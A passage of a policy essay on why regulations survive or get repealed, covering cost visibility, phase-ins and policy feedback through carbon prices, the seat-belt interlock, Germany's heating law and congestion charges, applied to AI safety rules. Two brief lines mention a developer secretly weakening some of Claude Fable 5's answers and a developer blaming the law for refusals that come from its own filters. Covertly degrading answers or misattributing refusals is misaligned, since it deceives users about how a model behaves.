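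People would also have to believe they would get the money. Douenne and Fabre cite a survey in which 51% of Americans did not trust the government to pay the dividends it promised from a carbon tax. A government could reduce this doubt by making the first payment before the levy began, though it would have to borrow the money or take it from other taxes.

A rebate can protect a rule only if people would lose the money when the rule ended. Permit auctions meet this condition because there would be no permits to sell without the cap. A token tax might not, since a legislature could repeal the safety rule but keep the tax and the payments, much as Australia kept its tax cuts.

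A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could turn voters against safety rules. Its payments would grow with the companies' profits, so people who relied on the payments would lose money if a rule delayed a profitable model. Such a fund might still be a good way to share the gains from AI, but it would give the public some of the same reasons to oppose costly rules that other shareholders have.

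## Does keeping the cost out of sight protect a rule?

A rebate is meant to make people notice what they gain, but a government can also try to make the cost less noticeable. Two American studies suggest this works, at least for taxes.

*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) reports a three-week experiment in a supermarket in early 2006. As in most American shops, the shelf prices left out the sales tax, here 7.375%, and the cashier added it at the register. The researchers added tags to 750 taxed products showing the price with tax. Shoppers still paid the same amount, but demand for these products fell by 8%. Anyone who had already allowed for the tax had no reason to buy less, so many shoppers must have been ignoring it.

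The same study found that people cut their drinking more when a state raised its excise tax on alcohol, which is included in the posted price, than when it raised its sales tax. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones later ran a similar experiment with 2,998 online shoppers, who also reacted too little to taxes left out of the displayed price (*Attention Variation and Welfare*).

Shoppers who overlook a tax in a shop might still remember it when they vote. *E-ZTAX* (Finkelstein 2009) therefore looks at what governments do when a charge becomes harder to notice. Many American toll roads have replaced cash with electronic systems that deduct the toll as the car drives through. In 2007, Finkelstein surveyed 214 people at an antiques show in Massachusetts about a nearby toll road. Drivers who paid electronically knew much less about what they had paid than drivers who used cash, even among regular commuters.

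Finkelstein then collected the toll histories of 123 facilities and compared each one's tolls before and after it introduced electronic payment. Once drivers paid about 60% of tolls electronically, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash alone.

Part of the increase may not have been political, because drivers also became less sensitive to the toll, so operators could raise more money without losing as many of them. But the timing of increases depended less on local elections, which suggests that officials feared voters less. This is the best evidence here that a less visible charge is politically safer, although it concerns how high tolls rose, not whether they survived.

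If drivers don't notice a carbon price because it is hidden, they have no reason to drive less. A safety rule for companies avoids this problem because the companies know what it costs and change their behaviour whether or not their customers notice.

### Do voters prefer standards to taxes?

Efficiency standards and permit markets also raise prices, but the increase rarely has its own line on a bill. In *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,817 Americans about four ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions from power plants. They told respondents that each policy would cut emissions by 20%, so doubts about how well each one worked could not explain differences in support.

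Only 14% supported a tax on consumers' electricity, compared with 27% for a tax on power plants. The most popular option, a standard limiting each plant's emission rate, had less than 40% support. About half of respondents ranked the standard first, and 6% ranked the consumer tax first.

Respondents also chose larger emissions cuts under a standard than under a consumer tax, averaging 13% compared with 1% to 2%. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a majority would accept a cut of about 15% through a standard but only 5% through a consumer tax.

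Respondents most often gave electricity bills as the reason for these rankings, and they expected the standard to raise bills by less than either tax. Environmental economists in a separate survey expected the opposite. They reason that under a tax, the plants that can cut emissions cheaply do most of the cutting, while a standard makes every plant cut emissions, whatever the expense.

To see how large the waste can be, suppose two power plants emit 100 tonnes each and the government wants to cut the total by 40 tonnes. Cutting *x* tonnes costs the first plant *x*²/2 dollars and the second plant three times as much. A standard makes each plant cut 20 tonnes. Under a tax of $30 a tonne, each plant keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost it more than $30.

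| | Standard | Tax of $30 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut by the first plant** | 20 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| **Cut by the second plant** | 20 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| **Cost of the cuts** | $800 | $600 |
| **Tax on the remaining 160 tonnes** | None | $4,800 |
| **Total cost to the plants** | $800 | $5,400 |

The standard makes the cuts cost $200 more than they need to, an increase of a third. But if the plants pass all their costs on to customers, bills rise far more under the tax, because the plants also pay for every tonne they still emit. So the public may be right that the tax raises bills more, even though economists are right that the standard wastes money. The government could return the $4,800 it collects, but voters would have to notice the money and trust that it would keep coming.

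These numbers are invented, and the waste would be smaller if the plants had similar costs. A uniform testing rule for AI could be wasteful in the same way, because a developer with a low-risk model would have to run the same tests as one whose model could help someone build a weapon.

In Jiang and colleagues' survey, some respondents watched a video explaining that companies pass taxes on to customers. Afterwards, their support for the two taxes was more similar. Some of the preference for charging companies therefore comes from people not realising who ends up paying.

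A policy's name also affects how many people oppose it. Funke, Konc and colleagues (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities from a Citizen's Perspective*, described a carbon price to 13,665 people in seven European countries, calling it a tax for some and emissions trading for others. Opposition was eight percentage points lower when it was called emissions trading, though mostly because more people were neutral, not because more supported it. About 30% of the effect came from the belief that trading would cost less. Germany was the only country where calling it emissions trading did not reduce opposition.

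Catherine McKenna introduced Canada's consumer carbon charge as a minister. After its repeal, she told DW's *How not to sell a climate policy* (2025) that a permit market might have been easier to keep because it applies to companies, even though they usually pass the cost on.

Australia's carbon price is the main evidence against the idea that hiding a rule's cost protects it, since it lasted only two years even though companies paid it. People are unlikely to notice a hidden cost for themselves, but an opposition party can tell them about it every day. Standards can also lose their advantage if they force people to do something they would rather not.

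### The car that would not start

In August 1973 the US road safety agency began requiring an ignition interlock on new cars. The engine would start only after the driver had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the seat belt. The agency had wanted airbags or other automatic protection but turned to the interlock when these were delayed.

The interlock increased belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study that observed drivers on the road in several American cities. In 1974 cars, which had the interlock, 59% of drivers wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a light and a buzzer. The effect weakened as many owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it.

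In 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement, after voters sent letters of complaint whose "volume and vehemence" Time noted in *A No to Belts and Bags*. Congress cancelled the interlock and banned the agency from requiring one again. The ban was still in force 30 years later, according to the National Academies. The agency switched to a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without it.

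The interlock was inexpensive, so money doesn't explain the anger. Drivers noticed it because it stopped them from using their cars, and they had to deal with it on every trip. It also forced most of them to change a habit, since only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts at the time, according to the Marist Poll.

The agency had some warning from one study of the interlock that it had paid for, in which a third of drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. The study also found no significant difference in belt use between cars with the interlock and cars with a buzzer. That result was misleading because the study used rental cars, which people are less likely to tamper with, and the buzzer did very little in private cars.

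Carmakers may have helped to end the interlock requirement. Mother Jones (1977) reported that some congressional staff believed Ford had written the amendment against it, and that industry lobbyists pushed it through. The letters could still have mattered, because an industry amendment passes much more easily when voters are already demanding the same thing.

In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection, such as airbags, by two to one over rules that forced them to buckle up. An airbag adds to the price of the car, but the driver doesn't have to do anything. All new cars eventually had airbags.

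Laws requiring people to wear seat belts are also very visible, and they have lasted. By 2002, every state except New Hampshire had one for adults. A driver can break a belt law and risk a fine, but could avoid the interlock only by tampering with the car. The public had also had another decade to get used to belts. A visible rule can therefore survive, but the interlock also forced people to comply at a time when few wanted to wear belts.

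### Germany's heating law

Germany's heating law became unpopular before it had cost anyone anything. The government planned to require every heating system installed from January 2024 to run on at least 65% renewable energy. This would have ruled out most new gas and oil boilers in a country where about three-quarters of homes burn fossil fuels for heat.

In February 2023 the tabloid BILD published a leaked draft of the law. In *Heating up the headlines*, Loschke, Braungardt and colleagues examined 333 BILD articles on the law and found the nickname "heating hammer" 228 times. More than 1,100 articles elsewhere in the German press also used it.

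*The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* (Kistinger, Kögel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that switching an average house to a heat pump typically cost €20,000 to €53,000, including any insulation or other work the house needed. DW puts an ordinary gas or oil heater at about €7,000. The government promised subsidies but did not settle the details until the end of December 2023, almost four months after parliament passed the law. For most of 2023, homeowners could read about the cost without knowing how much help they would get.

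The parties in the federal government lost votes in the places where the law would cost most. Kistinger and colleagues studied the October 2023 elections in Bavaria and Hesse, comparing them with Lower Saxony, which had voted a year earlier. In the most affected municipalities, the conservative opposition gained 6.5 percentage points relative to less affected ones and the far right gained 2.4, while the federal governing parties lost 2.9.

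This suggests that newspaper headlines caused only part of the political damage. People all over Germany could read about the "heating hammer", but the damage was greater where buildings were more expensive to convert.

Many people who faced little direct cost also felt threatened. For *Not in My Basement*, Bechtel, Blossey and Michel (2026) surveyed 2,377 Germans about a year after the law took effect. A third owned homes with fossil fuel heating, the group most directly exposed, but 46% said the law affected their household's finances. Among supporters of the far-right AfD, 37% owned such homes and 60% said their finances were affected. Of those who felt affected, a third mentioned rising heating costs, and the researchers think some were blaming the law for the earlier jump in gas prices.

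The law parliament passed in September 2023 was much weaker than the draft. For existing buildings, the 65% rule would apply only once towns had finished their heating plans, which were due between 2026 and 2028. Owners could also repair old boilers and keep using them. The law remained unpopular despite these concessions. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which giving property owners accurate information about the law did not significantly change their attitudes or their own heating plans.

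The conservatives promised to abolish the heating law and won the 2025 election. n-tv's *Bundestag beschließt das neue Heizungsgesetz* (2026) reports that parliament voted for a replacement law on 10 July 2026. Homeowners can again install gas and oil boilers, but the fuel must become cleaner. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany adopts new heating energy rules amid widespread criticism*, the share of biogas and other climate-friendly fuels is due to rise from 10% in 2029 to at least 60% by 2040.

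Argus Media's *Germany mulls 2045 climate neutrality in building law* (2026) reports that the government also planned a quota for companies that supply gas and heating oil. The quota moves the cost from a single large bill for a new heating system to the price of fuel, where it is harder to see. But the cost may not stay hidden. The think tank Agora Energiewende warns that clean gas could be scarce and expensive, especially for tenants, and by the 2030s the quota could feel much like a carbon tax.

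### Is it fair to hide the cost?

Hiding a cost can look like a way of evading voters' control. Finkelstein traces this worry to John Stuart Mill in 1848. The economist James Buchanan later argued that people underestimate taxes they can't easily see, so governments grow larger than informed citizens would want. Milton Friedman regretted helping to introduce the system under which American employers deduct income tax from wages, because it made the tax less visible. The finding that tolls depended less on elections after they went electronic supports these critics, since voters are supposed to control charges through elections.

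Defenders of hidden costs can reply that people rarely see what a regulation costs them. A restaurant doesn't list the cost of its fire exits on the bill, and few people would call that deceptive. A bill that did list it would also be incomplete, because it couldn't show the injuries the exits prevented.

This is a good answer when a government chooses a standard because it suits the problem. It is much weaker when the government knows a tax would cost society less but picks the standard because voters won't notice the price. In the power plant example, that choice would cost the public an extra $200. A reasonable compromise is to publish an honest estimate of the cost while parliament debates the rule, without printing it on every bill afterwards.

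Hidden costs can also do more damage when people find out about them. The sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother argues that people's support for climate policies depends on the net cost they expect, which depends partly on their trust in politics. If so, voters who catch a government hiding the cost of one rule may also expect the next one to cost more than it seems to.

Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers fits this argument, since it caused more anger than the refusals users could see.

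### Which AI requirements would users notice?

The table ranks AI safety requirements from least to most visible to ordinary users. The order is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Requirement | What users would notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety policies and incident reports** | Nothing | Never |
| **Tests and audits during development** | Usually nothing | Only if they delay a release |
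| **Monitoring of models** | Slightly higher prices or tighter usage limits | All the time, but with no obvious cause |
| **Limits on training** | Better models that never arrive | Mainly if people in other countries have them |
| **Approval before release** | A late release | Mainly if the company has already announced the model |
| **Identity checks** | A request for documents | At sign-up, or every time they log in |
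| **Required refusals** | A request that the model won't answer | Whenever a filter flags a request |
| **Withdrawal of a model already in use** | The loss of a tool they rely on | Immediately |

The size of a rule's cost has little to do with how visible it is. A limit on training could cost the public far more than an identity check, yet few users would notice the limit unless foreign companies released better models.

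Required refusals would resemble the seat-belt interlock most closely, because they stop people from using a product at the moment they want it. They could be harder to get past, since a driver could fasten the belt and leave, but a biologist with a legitimate question may have no way to satisfy the filter. However, a narrow filter would affect few requests, while the interlock affected every trip. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, is also less disruptive than giving no answer.

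Identity checks would resemble the interlock if users had to pass one in every session. A single check when they open an account would be more like registering a car, an occasional nuisance. Either way, some users would try to get around the rule, as drivers did when they disconnected their interlocks. They could switch to a foreign service or run a downloaded model themselves, and the rule would then protect less while still annoying everyone who obeyed it.

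Rules for businesses that use AI could go wrong the way Germany's heating law did. Suppose a draft law set a deadline for small firms to replace or certify their hiring software. Each owner would expect to pay a lot, but nobody would know exactly how much until the details were final. Owners would probably complain long before the deadline, and firms that the law didn't cover might join them.

The legislature doesn't fully control how visible a rule is. When the law requires a refusal, an AI developer could add a sentence naming the law and the politicians who voted for it, much as Ontario put carbon charge stickers on petrol pumps. The developer could also blame the law for refusals that came from its own cautious filters, and users couldn't easily check.

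A government that wants to avoid another interlock can require developers to do most of the safety work before release, by testing models and fixing dangerous abilities. But some harm depends on what a particular person asks for. A model that can help design vaccines may also be able to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and preventing that may mean refusing some requests. A law could reduce the annoyance by requiring refusals only on the most dangerous subjects and giving qualified researchers a quick way to get access.

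## Does phasing a rule in help it, or give opponents time?

A government can also try to make a cost easier to accept by introducing it gradually. The practical case for this is strongest when people own equipment that lasts for years. A family with a new gas boiler loses far less if it has to replace the boiler in fifteen years than if it has to replace it next winter.

*Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) simulates a government imposing a permanent carbon tax with no warning or phase-in. The tax is high enough to bring renewable energy to half of the total. Output and consumption fall immediately, because fossil energy costs more from the first day, while clean capacity takes years to build. The simulation assumes that nobody doubts the tax will last. In practice, such doubt would probably slow construction further.

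Early steps can also cost very little. The EU's second carbon market covers fuel for heating and road transport. Companies had to start monitoring and reporting emissions in January 2025, years before anyone would pay for a permit, according to Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2026). This lets officials find mistakes in the data before those mistakes do any harm.

The political case against a phase-in is that opponents can start campaigning as soon as a rule passes, while its supporters have no results to show. Some of the fiercest fights over Australia's carbon price and Germany's heating law took place before either had cost anyone anything. A phase-in also gives opponents a start date they can try to postpone, and a legislator who would never vote to abolish a safety rule may agree to delay it by a year.

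### A new fight every April

Canada scheduled eleven increases in its consumer carbon charge, one every 1 April from 2020 to 2030. The later increases were C$15 a tonne, or about 3 cents on a litre of petrol. Because everyone knew the dates in advance, opponents could plan protests and advertising around increases that drivers might otherwise have missed among the ordinary movements of the oil price. Five increases went ahead before the government ended the charge on 1 April 2025, the day the sixth was due.

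If each increase gave opponents a 5% chance of stopping the schedule, the chance of getting through all eleven would be only about 57%. A government that imposed the full charge at once would do better as long as its risk of losing the charge was below 43%. The 5% is invented, and the real risk could fall as people got used to the charge, or rise with inflation, as it seems to have done in Canada.

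A yearly increase isn't always fatal. Ireland's carbon tax also rises every year, and it has lasted since 2010.

### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm started its congestion charge trial at the full rate. From 3 January 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed the inner-city boundary. The trial ended on 31 July, and residents voted on the charge in September.

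The Social Democrat who became mayor in 2002 had promised not to introduce a charge, but the Greens demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. Shortly before the trial began, only about a third of residents said they would vote for the charge.

Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and much of it returned when the trial ended. In the referendum, 53% of valid votes in the city were in favour of the charge, but most suburban municipalities that held their own votes rejected it. The centre-right parties that won the national election on the same day had opposed the trial, but they made the charge permanent in August 2007. By 2011 about 70% of residents supported it.

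One explanation is that people saw the benefit, since the queues shrank almost at once. The cost also turned out smaller than many had feared, because most residents did not drive across the boundary every day. The city had added bus services in August 2005, before people had to pay the charge. Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who worked on the charge, stresses habit. Many drivers who made fewer trips did not realise they had changed their behaviour. And once the centre-right adopted the charge and promised to spend the revenue on roads, no large party had much reason to attack it.

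These explanations are hard to separate, and the result in Stockholm was close. Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, and 57% of its voters rejected it in an advisory referendum the next year. Politicians kept it because they needed the money for transport projects. Edinburgh asked its residents in 2005 without trying a charge first, and about three-quarters said no. Experience with a charge probably helps it win support, but doesn't guarantee a majority.

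### New York's charge

New York State approved a congestion charge for Manhattan in 2019, but drivers did not pay it until 5 January 2025. The long wait nearly ended the plan. In June 2024, weeks before the planned start, Governor Kathy Hochul postponed the charge indefinitely (Uebelacker 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). She revived it after the November elections with a peak rate of $9 instead of $15. The rate is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, so New York now has two scheduled increases like Canada's.

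The charge began 15 days before Donald Trump, who had promised to end it, returned to the White House. His administration withdrew federal approval that February. In March 2026 a federal judge, Lewis Liman, ruled against the administration, which appealed in June. According to Yemi's *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge's 'breathtaking' rebuke*, the administration's lawyers argue that a federal agency can simply change its mind, although the agreement that authorised the charge has no clause allowing this. New York answers that the federal government needs a justification to abandon such agreements, according to Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*.

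Drivers are still paying the toll, and the courts have so far sided with New York. In July 2026 the appeals court also rejected two suburban counties' attempt to stop it. Hochul, who had once shelved the charge, said it was "here to stay", according to Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026). In November the federal government even offered $100 million to help other large cities manage traffic, including through charges like Manhattan's (Nessen, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, 2026).

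The transit agency counted about 11% fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year, and Uebelacker reports that the toll raised $500 million for trains and buses. Opinion shifted towards the charge, as it had in Stockholm, but by less. In December 2024, a Siena poll found that New York State voters opposed the revived charge by 51% to 29%. By March 2025, they favoured ending it by only 40% to 33%, and voters in the city wanted to keep it. The second poll mentioned Trump's opposition to the charge, which may have made some Democrats more favourable to it.

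Cutting the starting rate by 40% did nothing to satisfy the federal government, but it may have made the charge easier for Hochul to revive and for drivers to accept. The starting date probably mattered more. If the postponement had lasted a few months longer, Trump's officials could have withheld federal approval. Instead they had to try to revoke New York's existing approval, and a court stopped them.

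### Europe's second carbon market

The EU also passed its second carbon market in 2023 but planned to start charging only in 2027. EU countries then agreed to delay the start until 2028 as part of a deal on the bloc's 2040 climate target. Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026) reports that governments feared steep increases in energy prices that would hit low-income households hardest.

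After the first postponement, the war in Iran pushed energy prices up again in 2026, and more governments began asking for another delay. Eight countries oppose this, warning that it would endanger investment in clean technology and prolong dependence on imported fuel, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also wrote to the European Commission to reject further changes. Germany has charged for these emissions since 2021, while many other members do not, and in Der Spiegel's view Merz mainly fears a lasting disadvantage for German companies.

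Delaying one rule can weaken another. Germany planned to replace its own carbon price with the European one, but the European price has been delayed, so Germany will freeze its own price in 2027.

Governments have also strengthened the market's protection against high prices before it opens. The market will release extra permits if the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 money, which would add roughly 10 cents to a litre of petrol. In October 2026 ministers raised the number of extra permits it can release from 20 million to 40 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). This may make a price shock, and so another postponement, less likely, but it also means more emissions whenever the extra permits are released.

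Delaying a rule postpones its benefits as well as its costs. Governments delayed ETS2, the EU carbon market for heating and road fuels, partly to protect poorer households, but those households will also wait longer for the money it would provide. In the *Joint letter calling upon EU Member States to implement ETS2*, the European consumer organisation BEUC and about 50 other groups and companies argue that early revenue would help vulnerable households renovate their homes or replace gas boilers, and would make the market more acceptable.

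### A model of voter backlash

*Voter backlash can derail carbon taxes, mixed climate policies more effective* (Carbon Pulse, September 2025) reports a modelling study in which high carbon taxes led to backlash and reversal, while mixtures of subsidies, regulations and moderate taxes were more durable. Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt (2024) explain the mechanism in their preprint *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party*, the source of the figures below.

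The model simulates an economy in which 50 firms make machines, 200 firms use the machines to make consumer goods, and one company supplies electricity. Every four years the country elects either a green party, which applies a strong climate policy, or a brown party, which cancels it. The green party's chance of winning is:

*P* = 0.5 + *αT* − *σβ*(*U*₁ − *U*₀) − *σγ*(*U*₁ − *U*₂) − *σεN*

Here *T* is global warming so far, and 3 degrees of it adds 12 percentage points to the green party's chance. *U*₁ is average unemployment in the term just ended, *U*₂ the average in the term before, and *U*₀ what unemployment would have been without climate policy. *N* is the number of terms in a row the governing party has served. The sign *σ* is +1 if the greens are in office and −1 if they are not, so voters punish whoever governs for high unemployment, rising unemployment and staying too long. Di Benedetto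 and colleagues set the weight on unemployment, *β*, using betting odds on American presidential elections, and assumed *γ* had the same value.

Each policy was run three ways: with the greens always governing, with a coin toss deciding each election, and with the formula deciding each election. The policy in the table is a carbon tax high enough to keep warming below 2 degrees if the tax is never interrupted.

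| Who governs | Warming by 2100 under the high tax |
|---|---|
| **Always the greens** | 1.8 degrees |
| **A coin toss every four years** | About 3 degrees |
| **Voters, following the formula** | 3.5 degrees |

The tax pushes unemployment to 17.6% in its early years, compared with 4.4% without it. In one run this cut the greens' chance of re-election to 30%, and they lost. Elections add 1.7 degrees of warming in total. The coin toss alone accounts for about 1.2 of them, so most of the damage comes from interruption, and the other half a degree comes from voters punishing the greens. When the government used the revenue to subsidise wages, unemployment stayed near normal and voters no longer punished the greens, but warming still reached around 3 degrees.

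A mixed policy taxed only the firms that make machines and banned new fossil fuel power plants 16 years after announcing the ban. It limited warming about as well as the high tax when the greens were always in power, but with elections it did better than the tax and caused less unemployment.

The 16-year notice period is a phase-in, and the brown party can interrupt it. Whenever that party wins, it withdraws the announcement, and the countdown pauses until the green party returns to power. If each party has an even chance of winning every election, it takes eight terms on average, or 32 years, to reach the four green terms the ban needs. The policy still works fairly well because the electricity company prepares during green terms by building clean plants, which last 60 years and make later ones cheaper to build. In the model, a phase-in can work despite interruptions if it leads companies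 to make investments that a later government can't undo.

Di Benedetto and colleagues say they wanted to explore how such a system behaves, not to make exact predictions, and several assumptions favour their conclusion. In the model, either party can reverse everything overnight, and the brown party does nothing for the climate. Voters respond to unemployment, warming and boredom but not to fuel prices, which mattered far more in France and Canada, where unemployment came nowhere near 17.6%. The model also never compares the same tax with and without a phase-in. *Integrating public opinion and political dynamics into (agent-based) integrated assessment modelling* (Di Benedetto, Lackner and colleagues, 2026) outlines a later version that replaces the single block of voters with households whose opinions can differ.

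A related model suggests that public support for a rule may be lowest in its early years. *Opinion dynamics meet agent-based climate economics* (Lackner, Fierro and Mellacher, 2025) simulated 133 combinations of carbon taxes and ways of spending the revenue in the EU. Effective taxes lost support at first because the transition was expensive, then gained it as the fossil fuel industry shrank and lost influence. Spending the revenue on both clean energy subsidies and payments to households raised support from the start.

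### Three ways to phase in an AI rule

A legislature can phase in an AI safety requirement by date, by company size or by what a model can do.

Setting a date is the simplest way to phase in a rule, because every company knows when to be ready. A date is also the easiest trigger to postpone, because a legislature can change it even if the risk hasn't changed. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's duties.

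Starting with the largest companies keeps the number of opponents small, and those companies can afford to comply. But each later step brings in firms that are more numerous, poorer and viewed more sympathetically by voters, so the law may never be extended beyond the largest companies. Until it covers small companies, one of them could take a powerful model that someone else had published, adapt it for a dangerous use and remain exempt.

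Under a capability threshold, the duties begin when a model can do something specific, such as give real help with making a biological weapon. Opponents have no start date to attack, and the costs begin when the risk does. But someone has to test for the ability, and a developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to test lightly or dispute the results. Several companies might also cross the threshold within months of each other, so a rule that had imposed no costs for years could suddenly delay several products. A law could limit both problems by requiring independent tests and making developers prepare before they reach the threshold.

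A government could also offer help before it imposes requirements. Wei Peng, a climate policy researcher, points out in *What About Emissions?* that subsidies often come before carbon prices because they create concentrated benefits instead of visible costs. Similarly, a public institute could offer AI companies free testing for a year or two before a law made testing compulsory. Companies would learn what the tests involved, and some might find faults they were glad to fix.

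A trial of an AI safety rule would be less persuasive than Stockholm's, because drivers could see the emptier roads, while a tested model looks the same to users as an untested one. The trial could still show that the rule costs less than people feared, which would help most when opponents had greatly exaggerated the cost.

### Is a two-year delay as bad as repeal?

If a carbon charge would otherwise run for 30 years at a steady rate, starting two years late removes about 7% of its effect. An AI rule may be useful for a much shorter time, because new models can make its tests obsolete. A two-year delay removes half the effect of a rule that would have been useful for four years, and all the effect of one that would have been useful for two, unless the legislature uses the time to update the tests.

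Some effects of the delay are permanent. If a developer releases one major model a year, the two-year delay lets two models reach the public without the required tests, just as repeal would. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model once it has published the weights (the numbers needed to run it).

For later models, postponing a law is not the same as repealing it, because the law still exists. A legislature can bring a date forward after an accident more easily than it can write a new law, and companies that believe the new date will hold can hire testers while they wait. They have less reason to do so if they expect a second postponement, which is now a real possibility for the EU's carbon market.

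Fast progress also weakens the argument for giving frontier developers a long time to adapt. They have no boilers or 60-year power plants to write off, and they replace their main products about once a year. A few months should be enough to write a safety policy or set up a system for reporting incidents, though training independent auditors could take longer. A hospital or small employer that has signed a long contract for AI software has a much better claim to two years' notice.

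## Do rules create defenders strong enough to keep them?

In positive policy feedback, a rule leads companies to make investments that give them a reason to fight its repeal. A company that has hired staff, signed contracts or bought equipment because of a rule may lose money if the rule ends. As companies come to expect the rule to last, they make further investments that pay off only if it does.

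A company that has already paid to comply with a safety rule has a financial reason to defend it only if repeal would lose the company more than it saves. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI developer has spent $20 million on a testing system that the law requires, and the system costs $5 million a year to run. Repeal wouldn't return the $20 million, but it would save the $5 million a year, so the developer should welcome it. Now suppose repeal would also let a rival enter the market without building such a system, and the rival would take $12 million a year of the developer's profits. Repeal would then leave the developer $7 million a year worse off, so it should defend the law. An outside tester has a more straightforward reason to defend the law, because repeal could put it out of business.

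Feedback can also be negative. SoRelle (2025) reviews *Countermobilization*, in which the American political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that a backlash needs motives (people expect to lose something substantial), means (they have the money and organisation to fight) and opportunities (there is a court, legislature or election where they can win). SoRelle objects that this definition covers much of ordinary politics, such as an industry resisting a new cost, and suggests keeping the word for groups that fear losing status. By that standard, a developer lobbying against an audit isn't part of a backlash, though it could still get the audit abolished.

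### How Europe's carbon market won over its opponents

When the European Commission proposed a carbon market for power stations and heavy industry in 2001, Germany considered blocking it. Most energy-intensive industries, such as steel and cement, wanted voluntary agreements instead. In *Disaggregating the dependent variable in policy feedback research*, Moore and Jordan (2020) used documents and 32 interviews to trace how nearly all of these opponents came to accept the market within a few years of its start in 2005.

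Power companies got most of their permits free but raised their prices as if they had bought them, since they could have sold any permit they didn't use. Many made windfall profits. Traders and consultants built businesses around the market. Energy-intensive industries also received free permits and gradually shifted from asking for a different policy to lobbying for more permits.

This support came with weaker climate protection. Governments gave away 97% of the permits in the first two trading periods. In the first, they issued more than companies needed, and the price fell from €30 to almost nothing by 2007. Companies had also been playing governments off against each other to get more permits. Frustrated by this, the governments accepted a single EU-wide cap in 2009 and agreed to auction more than half of the permits.

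The permit price collapsed again after the 2008 recession, but by then several groups wanted it to rise. A higher price made electricity from coal more expensive, so low-carbon power companies earned more, and governments earned more from permit auctions. Energy-intensive industries resisted, and even opposed tougher EU climate targets because a tighter cap would leave fewer free permits. Each group defended its own part of the market, and any gain for one came at another's expense, so large changes became difficult. Moore and Jordan call this "policy stability by stalemate".

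The carbon market gained defenders who wanted it to continue but did not all want it to cut emissions faster. In a more extreme case, American farmers have successfully defended government support for corn ethanol for years despite doubts about whether it helps the environment. An AI testing law could also last without clearly improving safety if the testers wanted the tests to continue and the developers wanted them to be easy.

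When a weak rule fails, it can also build support for a stronger one. The EU first tried to cut car emissions through a voluntary agreement with manufacturers, which was so weak that its failure strengthened the campaign for binding limits. A weak AI rule could have the same effect, but only if people could see that it had failed.

### Why do reforms come apart?

Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk*, is about what happens after a law passes. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, that the majority behind a law eventually loses power, while the groups that opposed it can regroup. President Obama's 2010 health care law survived ten years of attacks, but Congress removed several unpopular parts while keeping the popular ban on charging sick people more. The parts it removed included the penalty for not having insurance and a tax on expensive health plans. Economists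 had counted on that tax to control costs.

Patashnik cites research finding that an American government programme has a 4% to 5% chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years, including about a 1% chance of being ended. At 4.5% a year, about 37% of programmes would be changed or ended within ten years. Those that get through that first decade are much safer afterwards. AI safety rules may face higher risks, because many government programmes pay people who will object if the money stops.

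Like Jordan and Moore, Patashnik expects the most trouble for laws with thinly spread benefits and concentrated costs. For example, public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease may do a great deal of good but struggle to attract a broad coalition. The order of costs and benefits matters too. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, a 1988 reform of Medicare, the American health programme for older people, charged them immediately for benefits they would receive later. Their protests led to its repeal.

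Support from both parties helps a law last. Patashnik cites a study of repealed American laws, which found that laws passed by one party alone were more likely to be repealed, however many votes they had received. He also thinks organised groups matter more to a law's long-run survival than opinion polls taken when it passes, because those groups know exactly what the law gives them.

### Agencies that outlived Australia's carbon price

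Australia's carbon price came with new public bodies, and some of them lasted much longer than the price. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation had A$10 billion to invest in clean energy. Tony Abbott's government tried to abolish it, but the Senate rejected the bill twice. Clive Palmer, whose party's votes ended the carbon price in July 2014, wanted to keep the corporation. In 2016, Malcolm Turnbull, Abbott's successor from the same party, dropped the plan to close it. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which gives grants, also survived but lost part of its budget.

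The two bodies had some advantages over the carbon price. They gave money to identifiable companies and added nothing to anyone's electricity bill. The corporation also expected to get its money back with a return, so closing it would have saved the government little.

But the companies it financed did not save it on their own. It was only about two years old when Abbott tried to close it, and it survived because Labor, the Greens and then Palmer had enough votes in the Senate. With a different Senate, it would probably have disappeared along with the carbon price. The votes gave it time to build a client list and a record of profitable lending, which made it harder to attack later.

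### A climate law that mostly paid the other party's voters

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a much larger attempt to create defenders. It offered companies tax credits for clean energy and for building the factories that supply it. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs were due to go to districts with Republican representatives. No Republican had voted for the law, but to repeal it, Republicans would have to vote against investment and jobs in their own districts.

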